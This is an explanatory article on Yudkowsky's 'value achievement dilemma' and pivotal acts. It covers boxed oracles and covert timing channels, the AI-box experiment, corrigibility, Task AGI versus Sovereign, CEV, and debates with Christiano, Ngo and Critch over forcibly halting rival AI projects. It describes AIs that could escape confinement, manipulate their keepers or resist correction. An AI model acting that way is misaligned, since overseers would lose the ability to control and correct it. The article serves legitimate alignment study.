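# Yudkowsky's "value achievement dilemma": routes from advanced AI to a good future

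## The question and the test, 2015–2017

The value achievement dilemma is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for the question of how intelligent life from Earth can achieve an acceptable share of the value available to it. Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has argued since the early 2000s that advanced AI could end human life. He sets out the question in *Value achievement dilemma*, an entry on the wiki Arbital, and treats making advanced AI safe as one part of a wider problem. He grants that there may be other ways to secure a good future, but says they have to accomplish something comparable to what a safe and powerful AI would.

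Arbital was a website for explanations that its founders hoped would become a better Wikipedia. In *Arbital postmortem*, the programmer who built it with Yudkowsky recalls that work began in January 2015, that MIRI received a private version at the end of that year, and that the original project broke down in 2017. For much of that time Yudkowsky was the only person seriously using it. He wrote about 250,000 words there, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, a February 2025 notice from the team behind the discussion site LessWrong, which had moved Arbital's public text to its own site. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface for LessWrong, had already kept a copy for years. In *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, the LessWrong team dates most of the writing to about 2015–2017 and counts "pivotal act", a term central to the dilemma, among the ideas that readers had misunderstood.

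Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, and a superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field. AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that produce good outcomes when run. Yudkowsky uses "value" as a placeholder for whatever is in fact worth achieving, and treats the question of what that is as a separate problem. He does specify the scale, using the "cosmic endowment", which Arbital defines as all the stars that probes from Earth could reach. An acceptable share therefore means a share of what all that matter and energy could become.

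Yudkowsky had already compared strategies on this scale in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter for an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes. The chapter sorted proposals for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. Some need everybody, so a single defector or a small group can ruin them, and he thought these unworkable. Others need a majority of voters or governments and take decades of campaigning. The rest need only one group with enough talent, money and resolve to do a particular job. He usually trusted these most, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but far easier than changing world politics. He thought that slowing a dangerous technology needed a majority and that halting one tended to need everybody. For AI he settled on a very hard job for one group, ensuring that the first sufficiently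 powerful AI is friendly. His Arbital entry on the dilemma reflects the same preference, as none of the ways out it lists depends on an agreement between governments.

### Where a civilisation can come to rest

Yudkowsky holds that intelligent life from Earth has two stable states, extinction and superintelligence, an idea he credits to himself and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If people die out, and especially if they wreck the ecosphere in the process, a second intelligent species is unlikely to arise here. If life from Earth becomes superintelligent, it will presumably spread through the universe and stay superintelligent for as long as physics allows. Any other state, including the present one, is temporary, and civilisation will eventually end up in one of the two stable states.

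According to Arbital, a sufficiently advanced agent is very likely to keep its goals, or at least the framework by which it revises them. The usual reasoning is that an agent judges a proposed change to its goals as it would any other action, by its current goals, and by that standard the change nearly always looks like a loss. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people killed. The revision history on LessWrong shows that an older draft named the argument after Gandhi and stated the claim more strongly, saying that advanced agents "will be stable" where the current wording has "very likely".

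Together the two claims imply that the outcome of superintelligence's arrival is permanent. Minds that want what their creators' civilisation would want on full reflection will keep producing a great deal of value, while a misaligned AI will keep doing whatever it happens to want. Yudkowsky's standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is more paperclips and which turns everything it can reach into them.

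Yudkowsky lists some ways of missing the good outcome. Careless developers might build an AI with the wrong goals, which then improves itself in a rapid "intelligence explosion". Engineered viruses might destroy so much of civilisation that the survivors die out before they recover the necessary technology. Rival powers with nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, might fight a war that kills everything. He also lists ways of reaching the good outcome, which include an autonomous AGI with fully good goals, a more limited AGI able to prevent the creation of hostile ones, and humans with enhanced intelligence who are able and motivated to solve alignment. The enhanced humans could be, for example, a cluster of 64 people whose brains exchange information through computer interfaces.

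The premise most open to doubt is that no state between extinction and runaway intelligence can last. Yudkowsky was more tentative in the 2008 chapter. He compared runaway intelligence to a pen balanced on its point, where the slightest tilt leads to more tilt, just as smarter systems make themselves smarter still. A dead planet circling its star is stable. But he conceded that this reasoning is logically flawed, since minds have motives and do not slide blindly into stable states. He also conceded that extinction exerts no pull, because being nearly extinct is very different from being extinct. The Arbital entry describes the two states as "attractors" without either concession.

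The chapter has a better argument for the same conclusion, based on accumulated risk. People who never aged would still eventually die in accidents, and a species is in the same position. If a civilisation has the same chance *p* of being destroyed every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in ten thousand, that chance is about 37% over ten thousand years and practically zero over a million. Surviving for very long therefore requires reducing the yearly risk almost to zero, and Yudkowsky doubted that institutions with a record like that of the Cuban missile crisis could do it.

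This is a good argument against carrying on as now, but it does not show that only superintelligence could reduce the risk. Settling other planets might do so, as might an unusually durable system of government. Yudkowsky's pessimism about institutions is a judgement from history, and others could judge differently. The stability premise is also incomplete because it concerns only single agents. A future with many powerful minds that want different things might keep changing through bargaining or conflict, even if each mind's goals stayed fixed.

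Still, the rest of the framework requires only that some events in the coming decades could determine the long-run outcome and that most could not, which is a weaker claim than the full argument.

### The double test

Yudkowsky treats the dilemma as the parent problem of both AI alignment and intelligence amplification, the problem of how to create smarter humans "preferably without driving them insane". Alignment includes narrower questions: how to build AIs that want good things, how to pick out those good things in the AI's own decision-making, how to keep an AI from resisting correction when its builders have made a mistake, and how to contain it if it misbehaves anyway. He separately lists the value selection problem, which is what to put in place of the word "value". In this scheme, alignment is a means of resolving the dilemma, and someone could in principle resolve it another way.

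According to Arbital, such a route is a better choice than aligned AI only if it is easier or safer than the easiest form of AI alignment that would be enough to change humanity's situation. Its success must also change that situation by opening "a clear path to victory."

The first condition is harder to meet than it might look because it compares a rival plan with the *easiest* sufficient form of alignment. Showing that nobody can build a perfectly benevolent AI isn't enough, because a Task AGI, which only carries out limited orders from people, might be sufficient if it could stop others from building something worse. The rival plan must be easier than that too. How hard the condition is to meet depends on facts nobody knew in 2015. If even this limited kind of alignment proved hopeless, nearly any other plan would meet the first condition, and only the second could rule it out.

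That second condition concerns what happens after a plan succeeds. Proposals for safe AI often include a detailed account of why the system could do no harm, but very little about what anyone would do with it. Yudkowsky requires the proposer to assume the plan works exactly as intended and then explain how the world gets from there to a good future. He does not say how clear a "clear path" has to be, and his own examples imply a looser standard than the phrase does.

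### Pivotal acts and the deck of cards

Arbital's companion entry, *Pivotal act*, supplies terms for the second condition. A pivotal act is an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, either by securing a good outcome or by making one much more likely. An existential catastrophe makes a large negative difference over the same span. "Pivotal" originally covered both kinds of event, but by late 2021 researchers had narrowed it to the good ones. Human extinction would be an existential catastrophe, but self-driving cars all malfunctioning on one day and running people over would not, because humanity would recover.

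The definition is "guarded", Arbital's label for a term that people have a motive to stretch. A funder who fears that AI will kill everyone might offer grants for "AI safety". Applicants will prefer papers they know they can finish, such as papers on robotic lorries and unemployment, or on legal liability when a factory machine crushes a worker. An applicant who has to defend the relevance of the lorries can always argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile to one another, and hostile countries are worse at avoiding an AI arms race. Each of these claims may be true, but growth has many causes besides lorry drivers' employment, and hostility has many causes besides growth, so the lorries would have very little effect on the risk of an arms race. Arbital describes the result as a bait and switch, in which the threat of the end of the world attracts money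 that then goes to ordinary academic work.

Arbital accepts that the grand problems may be too hard, which is one argument for writing a modest paper that can be finished instead of an ambitious one that can't. But the modest paper is the right choice only if no neglected, workable problem offers a larger effect. Such problems probably do remain, because researchers tend to avoid questions on which they might make no progress at all.

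A deck of cards can illustrate the distinction numerically. Most of the cards are ordinary and stand for events like the release of a voice assistant or a strong chess program. A few are aces, which stand for superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. Someone deals cards until an ace appears, which ends the game. Because the first ace is equally likely to be any of the aces, the chance of a good ending is the share of aces that are red, however many ordinary cards are in the deck.

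Now suppose the deck holds a hundred aces, ten of them red. Replacing eighty black aces with red ones raises the chance of a good ending from 10% to 90%. This event is pivotal, even though the game continues and might still end badly. An event that raises the share of red aces from 50% to 51% is, in Arbital's words, "highly desirable, but not pivotal". Adding or removing an ordinary card, or dealing 1% more slowly, achieves nothing.

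Eighty separate gains of one percentage point would accomplish exactly what the single pivotal event does, and with so much at stake even one point would be worth an enormous amount. The definition doesn't imply any particular threshold between one and eighty. Arbital defends the category on practical grounds. Nobody would need it if there were solid numbers for the effect of each project, but nobody has them. Without them, a rule that admits any argument for a small benefit will admit almost everything, and people will choose among the candidates by what is comfortable to work on. The category is a reasonable discipline for people who have to guess, but it would be wrong to treat it as a measure of worth and read "not pivotal" as "not worth doing".

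Dealing more slowly has no value in the metaphor, because it only delays the first ace. In the real world, somebody might use the extra time to exchange black aces for red ones, a possibility that matters for later strategy. The deck can also contain a Joker that permanently stops any ace from coming up, which Arbital considers hugely significant though not necessarily good. A living civilisation that held this card would have a third stable state, which the argument from two stable states doesn't account for. Arbital's borderline cases include a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies, which is about as close to a Joker as politics could come.

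### Two machines that fail and one that passes

The main example of failure is a proposal to build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, instead of an AI that acts in the world. The proposer then learns about the AI-box experiment, a role-play in which one person, playing a confined AI, tries to talk another into letting it out, and about the more general worry that a smarter mind will find tactics its keepers could never have listed. So the proposer adds restrictions. The oracle runs inside three layers of simulation. It may output only formal proofs, in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (the standard axioms for nearly all of mathematics), of theorems that people have chosen in advance. No human reads the proofs. A separate, provably correct program checks each one and signals 1 if it proves the theorem and 0 if not, always at a fixed time so that the oracle cannot send a message by varying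 the delay. According to an older draft on LessWrong, the aim is for the oracle to influence the world only through a single binary digit, in a predictable way.

This oracle may well be safe, but it fails because it has no known decisive use. People would learn that certain theorems have proofs, and no one has a plan for saving the world with that knowledge. Arguing that the oracle would advance mathematics, which helps alignment research, repeats the lorry-driver argument, since many other things also advance mathematics. Yudkowsky's verdict applies only to known uses. According to Arbital, MIRI would make the oracle a research priority if a reader thought of a spectacularly clever use tomorrow.

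The other failure appears only in the revision history. An earlier draft on LessWrong described a genie, an AI that carries out orders. This genie does not rewrite itself, and its builders have designed it to model only mindless material systems, not people or other agents. The design is attractive because an AI that does not model human minds should have difficulty deceiving or manipulating people. The obvious use would be to have it make nanotechnology and then gently shut down every other AI project, for example by copying the software and sealing the hardware. But AI projects are human activities, so a genie that cannot model agents may be unable to identify them. It could still heal the sick or feed the hungry. The draft describes these as real goods but identifies no way for them to lead to victory.

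Arbital's entry on pivotal acts describes a very similar genie that passes the test. It too may not model human minds in great detail, and it too can build with nanotechnology. Its operators order it to make a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little simulation error as possible, and it can work out how to do so without simulating whole brains as test cases. The operators then upload some fifty researchers and run them ten thousand times faster than normal. At that rate a century of thought takes less than four days, and a calendar year gives the group half a million person-years to solve alignment and check the answer. There would have been no uploads without the genie, so its contribution is not just one of many similar ones.

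The two similar machines get opposite results partly because one is forbidden to model minds at all, while the other is only forbidden to model them in detail. The difference in their tasks matters more. Finding rival AI projects requires understanding what people are doing, whereas copying a brain mainly requires getting the physics right. The earlier draft had already made an exception for any way of producing enhanced humans that did not require modelling minds. The test therefore applies to a machine together with a use for it, and a machine that fails can pass once somebody thinks of a better use.

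The passing case also shows how loosely "a clear path to victory" can be read. Arbital says outright that the uploaded researchers might not succeed. They might not stay sane, and one old summary of the dilemma on LessWrong lists "insane smart uploads" among the potential existential catastrophes. The genie provides a much better chance of solving the problem, which easily fits the definition of a pivotal act but fits the stricter wording of the double test less well.

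### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

Arbital lists proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, among the events too small to count. It also lists curing cancer, which is "good for you, but it didn't resolve the alignment problem". A proof wouldn't resolve it either, and developers would go on building stronger systems afterwards, just as the dealer in the metaphor carries on after an ordinary card.

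More theorems would not obviously change the verdict. Hundreds contribute more to mathematics than one does, and a few might help alignment research, but that help would again come through the common pool.

But this verdict applies to the theorem, not to the system that proves it. The boxed oracle outputs only a 1 or a 0, and its proofs are discarded unread. A general AI model that writes proofs for people to read is different, because its proofs may teach them a method, and a model that can find a hard proof may also be good at other things, including AI research. In Yudkowsky's card metaphor, the theorem is an ordinary card, but the research that produces such a model is, on Arbital's account, the same process that keeps producing more powerful AIs and will eventually deal an ace.

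## The routes compared, 2015–2019

Yudkowsky's list includes autonomous AI, limited AI and smarter people as routes to a good future. Arbital also discusses a fourth route, a world government that controls AI development well enough to take its time. The two AI routes are forms of alignment, while smarter people and world government are possible alternatives to it, so the double test applies directly to those alternatives.

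### A Sovereign that acts on idealised wishes

A Sovereign is an AGI that pursues long-term goals on its own. In Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology*, it is the hardest kind of friendly AI to build, but also the kind its makers would be least tempted to misuse, because it neither needs nor accepts further direction. Its makers therefore have to choose the right goal in advance. Yudkowsky proposes coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which the AI does what people now living would want it to do if they knew more, thought longer and understood themselves better, as far as those wishes agree.

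Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes three directions in which the AI would extrapolate a person's present wishes. The first is towards more knowledge. If someone asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade, a friend who knows this will bring lemonade. The second is towards considering more arguments. A man who wants revenge on the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. The third is towards more self-knowledge and some added self-control. A campaigner who wants to outlaw green shoes may believe he is acting out of goodness, and drop the cause when he sees how much of his motive is bitterness towards people who wear them.

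The AI should leave things alone where the improved wishes still conflict. Nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI prevents that, but it doesn't interfere with pizza toppings. A strong wish held by a few people can outweigh a weak wish held by many, so the procedure isn't a majority vote. For example, a vegan minority could protect animals if hardly anyone else had a strong wish to harm them. If the procedure finds no agreement anywhere, Yudkowsky advises suspecting the definition of extrapolation before concluding that people have nothing in common.

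Weighing strong wishes against weak ones requires a bargaining rule. Bostrom proposed a "parliament" of competing views, in which each delegate has a random chance of becoming dictator if bargaining breaks down. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to this rule. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, the other 99% agree on what heaven would be, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the majority, the lottery has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing, so they would do better to hand over every resource in exchange for a promise of no harm. Yudkowsky added that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV.

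A commenter on the entry raised the more basic problem of whose wishes to count. Some people would give equal weight to everyone alive, while others would include animals, the dead or future generations, or give more weight to those who have more influence now. Yudkowsky defends "everyone alive" as a simple line that includes everyone who could object today. That is mainly an argument about avoiding conflict, and the commenter replied that equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, the people most able to disrupt the plan.

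These disputes matter less if nobody tries CEV first, and Yudkowsky thought nobody should. A CEV agent has an open-ended mission, and even phrases like "know more" are full of value judgements. Programmers would probably need to build an AI that can learn goals, teach it to do what people mean, and only then ask it to carry out CEV. He thought they were unlikely to get all of that right in the first smarter-than-human system. According to Arbital, if AGI is twenty years away or less, it is wiser to plan for a Task AGI, and rival groups can agree in advance to attempt CEV afterwards. That condition soon looked more likely to hold. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that senior staff considered shorter timelines more likely than they had before.

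A Sovereign does better than any other route on the second half of the double test, because a successful one would itself bring about the good future. But it is too difficult to attempt first.

### A Task AGI that does one decisive thing

A Task AGI can finish each order with a bounded amount of effort. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons why such an AI might be easier to make safe than a Sovereign. It can question its users before and during a task, if it notices that an order is ambiguous. It needs only enough power for the job, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Its builders also have much less to explain. Telling an AI what counts as curing cancer without killing patients or causing other harm is hard, but probably easier than describing everything worth wanting.

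Limiting an AI's effort is itself an unsolved problem. An AI told to paint one car pink should paint the car and stop. If its score keeps rising with extra effort, it has a reason to continue, and a powerful enough system might cover the universe in pink cars. An instruction to keep side effects small can fail in the same way if the AI reorganises everything within reach to minimise its measured impact. Yudkowsky thought aiming for a Task AGI might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". He still advised researchers to think about Sovereigns first, because people who start with limited systems tend to rule out problems too early.

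The double test compares other plans with the Task AGI, so the only question left for the Task AGI itself is whether it opens a path to a good future, which depends on the task. One of Arbital's candidates is to prevent anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence, ideally only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage. Success would give people time to work on a good future, but they would still have to use that time well.

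### Smarter people

Intelligence enhancement might produce people who can solve alignment even if present researchers can't. Arbital counts enhancement as pivotal only if the best enhanced humans are clearly smarter than the smartest unenhanced people. An expensive treatment that added about 5 IQ points, and did so unreliably in people who are already very bright, would not qualify. A widely used gene therapy that raised everyone to an IQ of at least 120 would be a borderline case. This is probably because alignment needs a few people of extraordinary ability more than it needs many able ones.

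A faster version is to upload researchers, as in the example of the genie and the fifty copies. But a scan detailed enough for uploading might also reveal the algorithms of the cortex and cerebellum. Someone could use those to build a brain-like AI with no concern for human values, which Arbital lists as a possible existential catastrophe. Even a successful method could produce brilliant but evil people.

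In the fifty-researcher example, a Task AGI builds the scanner, so the plan depends on alignment and can't replace it. Human enhancement without AI could be a real alternative if it were easier or safer than aligning a Task AGI and arrived in time. Methods that work only on embryos are probably too slow, since embryos take about two decades to become researchers. Enhanced researchers, like uploaded ones, might also still fail.

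### A government that watches every computer

*Coordinative AI development hypothetical* (Yudkowsky and alexei, the username of Arbital's programmer, 2015) imagines an effective world government that monitors all computers, so that rogue AI projects are no longer a concern, and asks what the ideal course of research would then be. The entry is a thought experiment and has no plan for creating such a government. It is meant to show which safety shortcuts people take only because they are in a hurry, and to let them work out the safest path without stopping "every 30 seconds" to worry about time. On a second look, some research that seems too slow might turn out to be possible to do faster.

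The entry treats this as an easier form of a path that uses only AI that does not improve itself and whose algorithms people know. Such systems would probably lose a race against less cautious ones, but there would be no race under the imagined government. On the first condition, coordination could make alignment much safer, provided that creating the government is easier than aligning a Task AGI. Yudkowsky's low opinion of plans that need everybody's cooperation suggests he thought creating the government wasn't easier.

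Arbital doesn't explain why it rates such a government as only a borderline case. The reason may be that nobody can tell in advance whether a given regime would stop dangerous AI permanently, like the Joker, or only delay it. But the same page lists a Task AGI that blocks hostile superintelligence *temporarily* as a potential pivotal act, and a government that blocked it for just as long would have the same effect. The different ratings make sense only if one has much less confidence in governments than in the machine and its operators, which is a political judgement that the definition of a pivotal act can't settle.

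### Task AGI first, CEV later

Together, the entries imply an order in which a project first builds a Task AGI and uses it to end the immediate danger, people then take their time deciding what they want, and no one builds a Sovereign until they have decided.

MIRI's plans from 2017 follow the same order. Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, drafted in 2017 and published in 2022, describes standards that an AGI project should meet. In the discussion below it, Rob Bensinger of MIRI quoted a strategy summary that the institute had shared in 2017. The summary works backwards in eight steps from a good long-run future. In chronological order, researchers first steer the field towards kinds of AGI that are easier to align. A trustworthy project then gains a technical lead and understands its own system in detail. It builds an aligned AGI with the minimum abilities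 for the job, and uses it on a small set of science and engineering tasks. These produce a technology that ends the "acute risk period", in which somebody could destroy the world soon after learning to build AGI. Humanity uses the stable period that follows to work out what it wants, and perhaps to solve alignment for fully autonomous systems.

MIRI presented this as the most likely way for things to go well, but did not predict that they would. Its main reason for the order was that people who make irreversible choices under severe time pressure will probably choose disastrously. Bensinger added that the stable period needn't be long in calendar time, because uploaded people running at high speed might finish all the necessary reflection in a few years.

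The order also assumes that a limited task is easier to align than CEV. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubted this in the same discussion in 2022. She argued that an agent's goals may have a short mathematical description, whereas "undesirable" is a very complex concept in an instruction to put a strawberry on a plate "without undesirable side effects". Yudkowsky replied that humans have no known utility function (a single consistent scale that ranks every outcome). He said an AI would have to infer people's wishes about situations far outside its training, and that it might be able to fool those people. He thought it would be much easier to train a system to accept correction.

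Bensinger conceded that the limited task might not be strictly easier, but he could not see anyone getting CEV to work within a few months or years of the first AGI, and an almost-correct version might create vast suffering. This is the stronger defence, but it supports doing the limited task first only if time is short. With decades of preparation and no rivals, Kosoy's approach would be much harder to dismiss.

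### Who gives the orders

Building a Task AGI first also puts people in charge of it. In *Moral hazards in AGI development*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses "moral hazard" to mean the danger that those who direct an advanced AGI will give in to temptation and use it in ways the rest of humanity would call bad, such as declaring themselves God-Emperors. This temptation returns with every new order given to a Task AGI, whereas with a Sovereign it comes mainly during development, when the programmers may not yet have unusual power.

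Overseers could check the programmers, but they face the same temptation and may be less trustworthy. Yudkowsky therefore proposes that the AI carry out a task only if both groups agree to it. This works only if neither group can bypass the other in practice. If the overseers could rebuild the technology in a month so that it obeyed only them, the programmers' veto would delay them by only about a month. The arrangement protects against one corrupt group, but not against collusion between the two. A veto could also block a task that everyone urgently needs.

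CEV reduces the temptation but doesn't remove it, because someone must still decide whether to inspect the result before the AI acts. In an example on Arbital, ancient Greeks build a CEV machine, look at its plan for the future, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. If they look, they may override a better judgement than their own, but if they refuse to look, a programming error could go unnoticed and turn their world into paperclips. One suggested compromise is to let a single volunteer inspect the plan and answer only "proceed" or "stop". The volunteer might do this in a room rigged with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop", so that nobody else learns what the plan contained.

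### The price of being careful

All these precautions take time. Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. The careless project takes every shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence. The careful one hurries where it can, but keeps its chance of success above 25%. Yudkowsky claims that in the ordinary case the careful project takes at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less.

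A project that would take two years if done carelessly would therefore take at least three if done carefully, because 50% adds one year. A four-year project would take at least six, since 50% and the two-year limit both add two years. A ten-year project would take at least twelve, because the two-year limit is less than the five years that 50% would add. To finish level with a careless rival, the careful project needs a head start of one year in the first case and two years in the others. It needs a longer head start to have time for the task that stops the rival. Secrecy also matters, because the careful project loses its head start if a rival steals its work.

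The main evidence that safety adds expense and time comes from other kinds of engineering. Most of the cost of a rocket goes into making sure it doesn't explode, and NASA has paid about 100 times the usual price per line for nearly bug-free code. Surgeons would presumably work faster if they could let 10% of their patients die. A careful AGI project would also need its own monitoring tools, perhaps including a separate AI to inspect the main one. It couldn't rent ordinary cloud servers if it didn't trust the provider with its code. Before each important action, its staff would talk with the AI at length about what it expected to happen.

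These comparisons make some delay very likely, but they don't establish that it would be 50%. Higher costs don't necessarily mean more calendar time, and a company that wants a useful product must do some of the work of making its AI obey anyway. Even so, a modest delay could be fatal in a close race. In a passage Bensinger quoted below Yudkowsky's document, Yudkowsky expected, at best, a period of three months to two years in which only a very few groups would have AGI. By his formula, a three-month lead leaves enough time for the extra care only if the careless project would take no more than six months.

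### Does the AI have to ask?

Human approval of each important step is one of the slowest parts of a careful project. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was developing a different approach, questioned in the comments on Arbital's entry whether a person needs to approve every step. He proposed modifying a safe Task AGI to consult a person only occasionally and otherwise act on its prediction of what the person would have said. If the predictions are good enough, the modified system should be about as safe as the original and far more competitive. The original needs a human for every medium- or long-term decision. People who rely on other AIs to help with such decisions would have to supervise those AIs too, so the demand for human effort could grow exponentially.

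Yudkowsky answered that predicting people reliably was the hard part. A cautious AI might make a burrito safely without knowing what humans would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. It would only have to keep its side effects small and report any large ones it expected. Predicting everything a person might object to requires far more knowledge of human values.

Christiano thought most mistaken predictions would be harmless. He argued that an AI doesn't need a subtle theory of value to predict that its user won't order it to kill the user. He claimed that the modified system would fail catastrophically only if the original would have too, or if it made an inaccurate prediction. Yudkowsky largely accepted this, but doubted that the AIs worth building could predict accurately at the most critical moments. He imagined an AI that watches a human look into nine barrels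 and say "red" each time. "Red" is a reasonable guess for the tenth barrel, but it is badly wrong if the balls in that barrel are white.

Small errors could also add up. Suppose a person would raise a vital objection about once in 100 rounds of orders. In any one round, silence is the most likely response, so an AI that always predicts the most likely response will never predict the objection. Christiano's modified system could reduce this danger by sampling responses in proportion to their likelihood, but this wouldn't help with an objection it had no reason to expect.

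The exchange brought the two closer on the logic than on the practical question of how well an AI could predict people before it became dangerous. Christiano's point about competition holds either way. A reader of Arbital's entry on the dilemma argued that a safe AI costing ten times as much as an unsafe one doesn't resolve it, unless very good coordination keeps people from using the cheaper system. A Task AGI can avoid this objection only if it acts decisively before the cheaper systems spread.

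### Wei Dai's success stories

In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had long written about AI risk, published a list of AI safety "success stories" that included these rival routes. His "Sovereign Singleton" is an autonomous AI that takes over the world and acts on human values. His "Pivotal Tool" is a Task AGI or oracle used for a decisive act. The "Corrigible Contender", which resembles Christiano's proposal, follows its users' short-term preferences, has no long-term preferences of its own, and competes with other AIs. In a fourth story, modest AIs improve people's lives while governments restrain more dangerous development. In a fifth, AI research assistants help a leading project extend its lead.

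Dai compared the stories by what each one needs, including a lead over competitors, strong global coordination and "human safety", meaning that people use their power well. A Sovereign needs human safety much less than a Pivotal Tool does. Failures of human safety include honest mistakes as well as moral hazard. Dai had warned that AI could give people power faster than their moral judgement could develop, or persuade them with convincing but wrong philosophical arguments. Requiring programmers and overseers to agree does not protect against a bad argument that convinces both.

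One reader of the list supposed that highly competent and careful people would use the Pivotal Tool to prevent such problems. Another replied that this makes failure less likely but leaves the plan just as dependent on those people. *Any further work on AI Safety Success Stories?*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, criticises Dai's list for mostly covering the form the AI takes and leaving out how civilisation would get there.

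## The dispute over pivotal acts, 2021–2022

Few people read Arbital, and the idea of a pivotal act reached a wider audience through chat transcripts that MIRI began releasing in November 2021. The first records a conversation that began on 5 September 2021 between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who was more hopeful about alignment.

Yudkowsky expected a short period in which only a few groups would have AGI. Before it ended, he argued, one of them would have to use its AGI to stop the others from destroying the world. If people could do this without AGI, they could do it now, and he knew of no way to. He also thought that every act strong enough lay outside the "Overton window", the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without scandal. He therefore used a stand-in, melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He said he didn't plan to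 do that and had something else in mind, which he didn't name, that would be easier to align and just as unacceptable politically.

As a gentler pivotal act, Ngo proposed building an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than people can. He thought this might be safer because the AI would be solving intellectual problems, not trying to achieve things in the world. In his view, humans want power partly because seizing it resembles what their ancestors evolved to do, and an AI trained only to answer questions would lack that history. Yudkowsky thought the proposal was more dangerous than an engineering task, because an AI that solves alignment has to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He also doubted that anyone could build the useful skill without the dangerous one, just as an AI that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue cars, though its makers might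 get it to refuse.

He allowed one exception. If aliens promised an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a computer-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, then a fairly shallow theorem-prover might save the world. Without such an offer, the theorem-prover lacks only a decisive use, as does the boxed oracle described on Arbital.

The two came closest to agreeing when they discussed degrees of ability. Yudkowsky thought that an AGI with the intelligence of a "village idiot", trained only in subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Ngo replied that evolution had done very little to adapt human brains to science, so an Einstein-level scientist should be much easier to build than an Einstein-level conqueror. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but said that people who don't know what the two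 skills have in common will overestimate the gap. Asked what that was, he said he'd had little luck explaining it to anyone. Such a bias is possible, but Ngo couldn't judge its size without the explanation.

The discussion also revealed a problem with the term "pivotal", which then covered catastrophes as well as good events. Destroying the world is much easier than saving it, so the question of how hard pivotal acts are had no sensible answer. On 16 November 2021, the day after the first transcript appeared, an editor narrowed Arbital's definition to good events, with Yudkowsky's consent.

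Some people came to use "pivotal act" for anything that delays AGI by a few years. In a LessWrong discussion in June 2022, one participant answered that a delay can qualify, but only if there is a plan for using it. By this standard, gaining six years is enough if a second plan succeeds whenever humanity survives for six years after AGI.

### Why a weak AI would not be enough

In June 2022, Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He set a low bar for success, asking only for an AGI that would carry out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

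His argument starts with competition. He supposes that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the strongest developers all hold back, they only postpone the problem, unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere. Building a merely harmless AI doesn't help either. He compares it to a sponge, which is also harmless but would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

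The leader therefore needs an AI strong enough to stop all the others, and Yudkowsky denies that any such AI could be "passively safe", meaning safe because it is weak. People can't stop the others now, because their opponents are about as capable as they are. To change this, an AI must do things people could not work out for themselves, and an AI that capable could also do great harm. Its builders would have to run it in conditions where it could kill everyone and rely on its design to prevent that, much as a nuclear reactor relies on constant control. Yudkowsky says nobody has named a "pivotal weak act", a way for a passively safe AI to stop the others, because none exists.

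Yudkowsky uses "burn all GPUs" to test other people's alignment proposals. He asks whether a given method could align a system capable of something that big. Many methods fail immediately because they work only on systems that are too weak. He calls the example a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act requires, and says a real project should choose something easier to align.

The argument is good against anyone who hopes that one small, safe machine will solve the whole problem, but it is weaker as a general proof. People fail to solve problems because they lack time, money and agreement as well as intelligence, and many moderately capable systems might supply some of what is missing. The argument also depends on AI becoming able to kill everyone before it becomes useful enough to prevent that. Yudkowsky's main evidence for this order is that people have looked for exceptions and found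 none.

### Critch's case against planning one

Andrew Critch, also an AI safety researcher, had argued against the strategy two months earlier in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He had heard dozens of people argue that the first group with safe AGI should use it to shut down all other AGI projects by force, and at least a dozen of them were serious. He used “force” to mean methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication, even if nobody is hurt.

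Critch first argues that such a plan harms the organisation that holds it, long before there is any AGI. Its staff must accept a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, so other institutions stop trusting it and working with it. The hostility then spreads within the organisation. As the team grows and people come and go, newcomers who express ordinary opinions start to look like possible traitors. If the team acquires a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves, and may do something rash that raises the risk of extinction.

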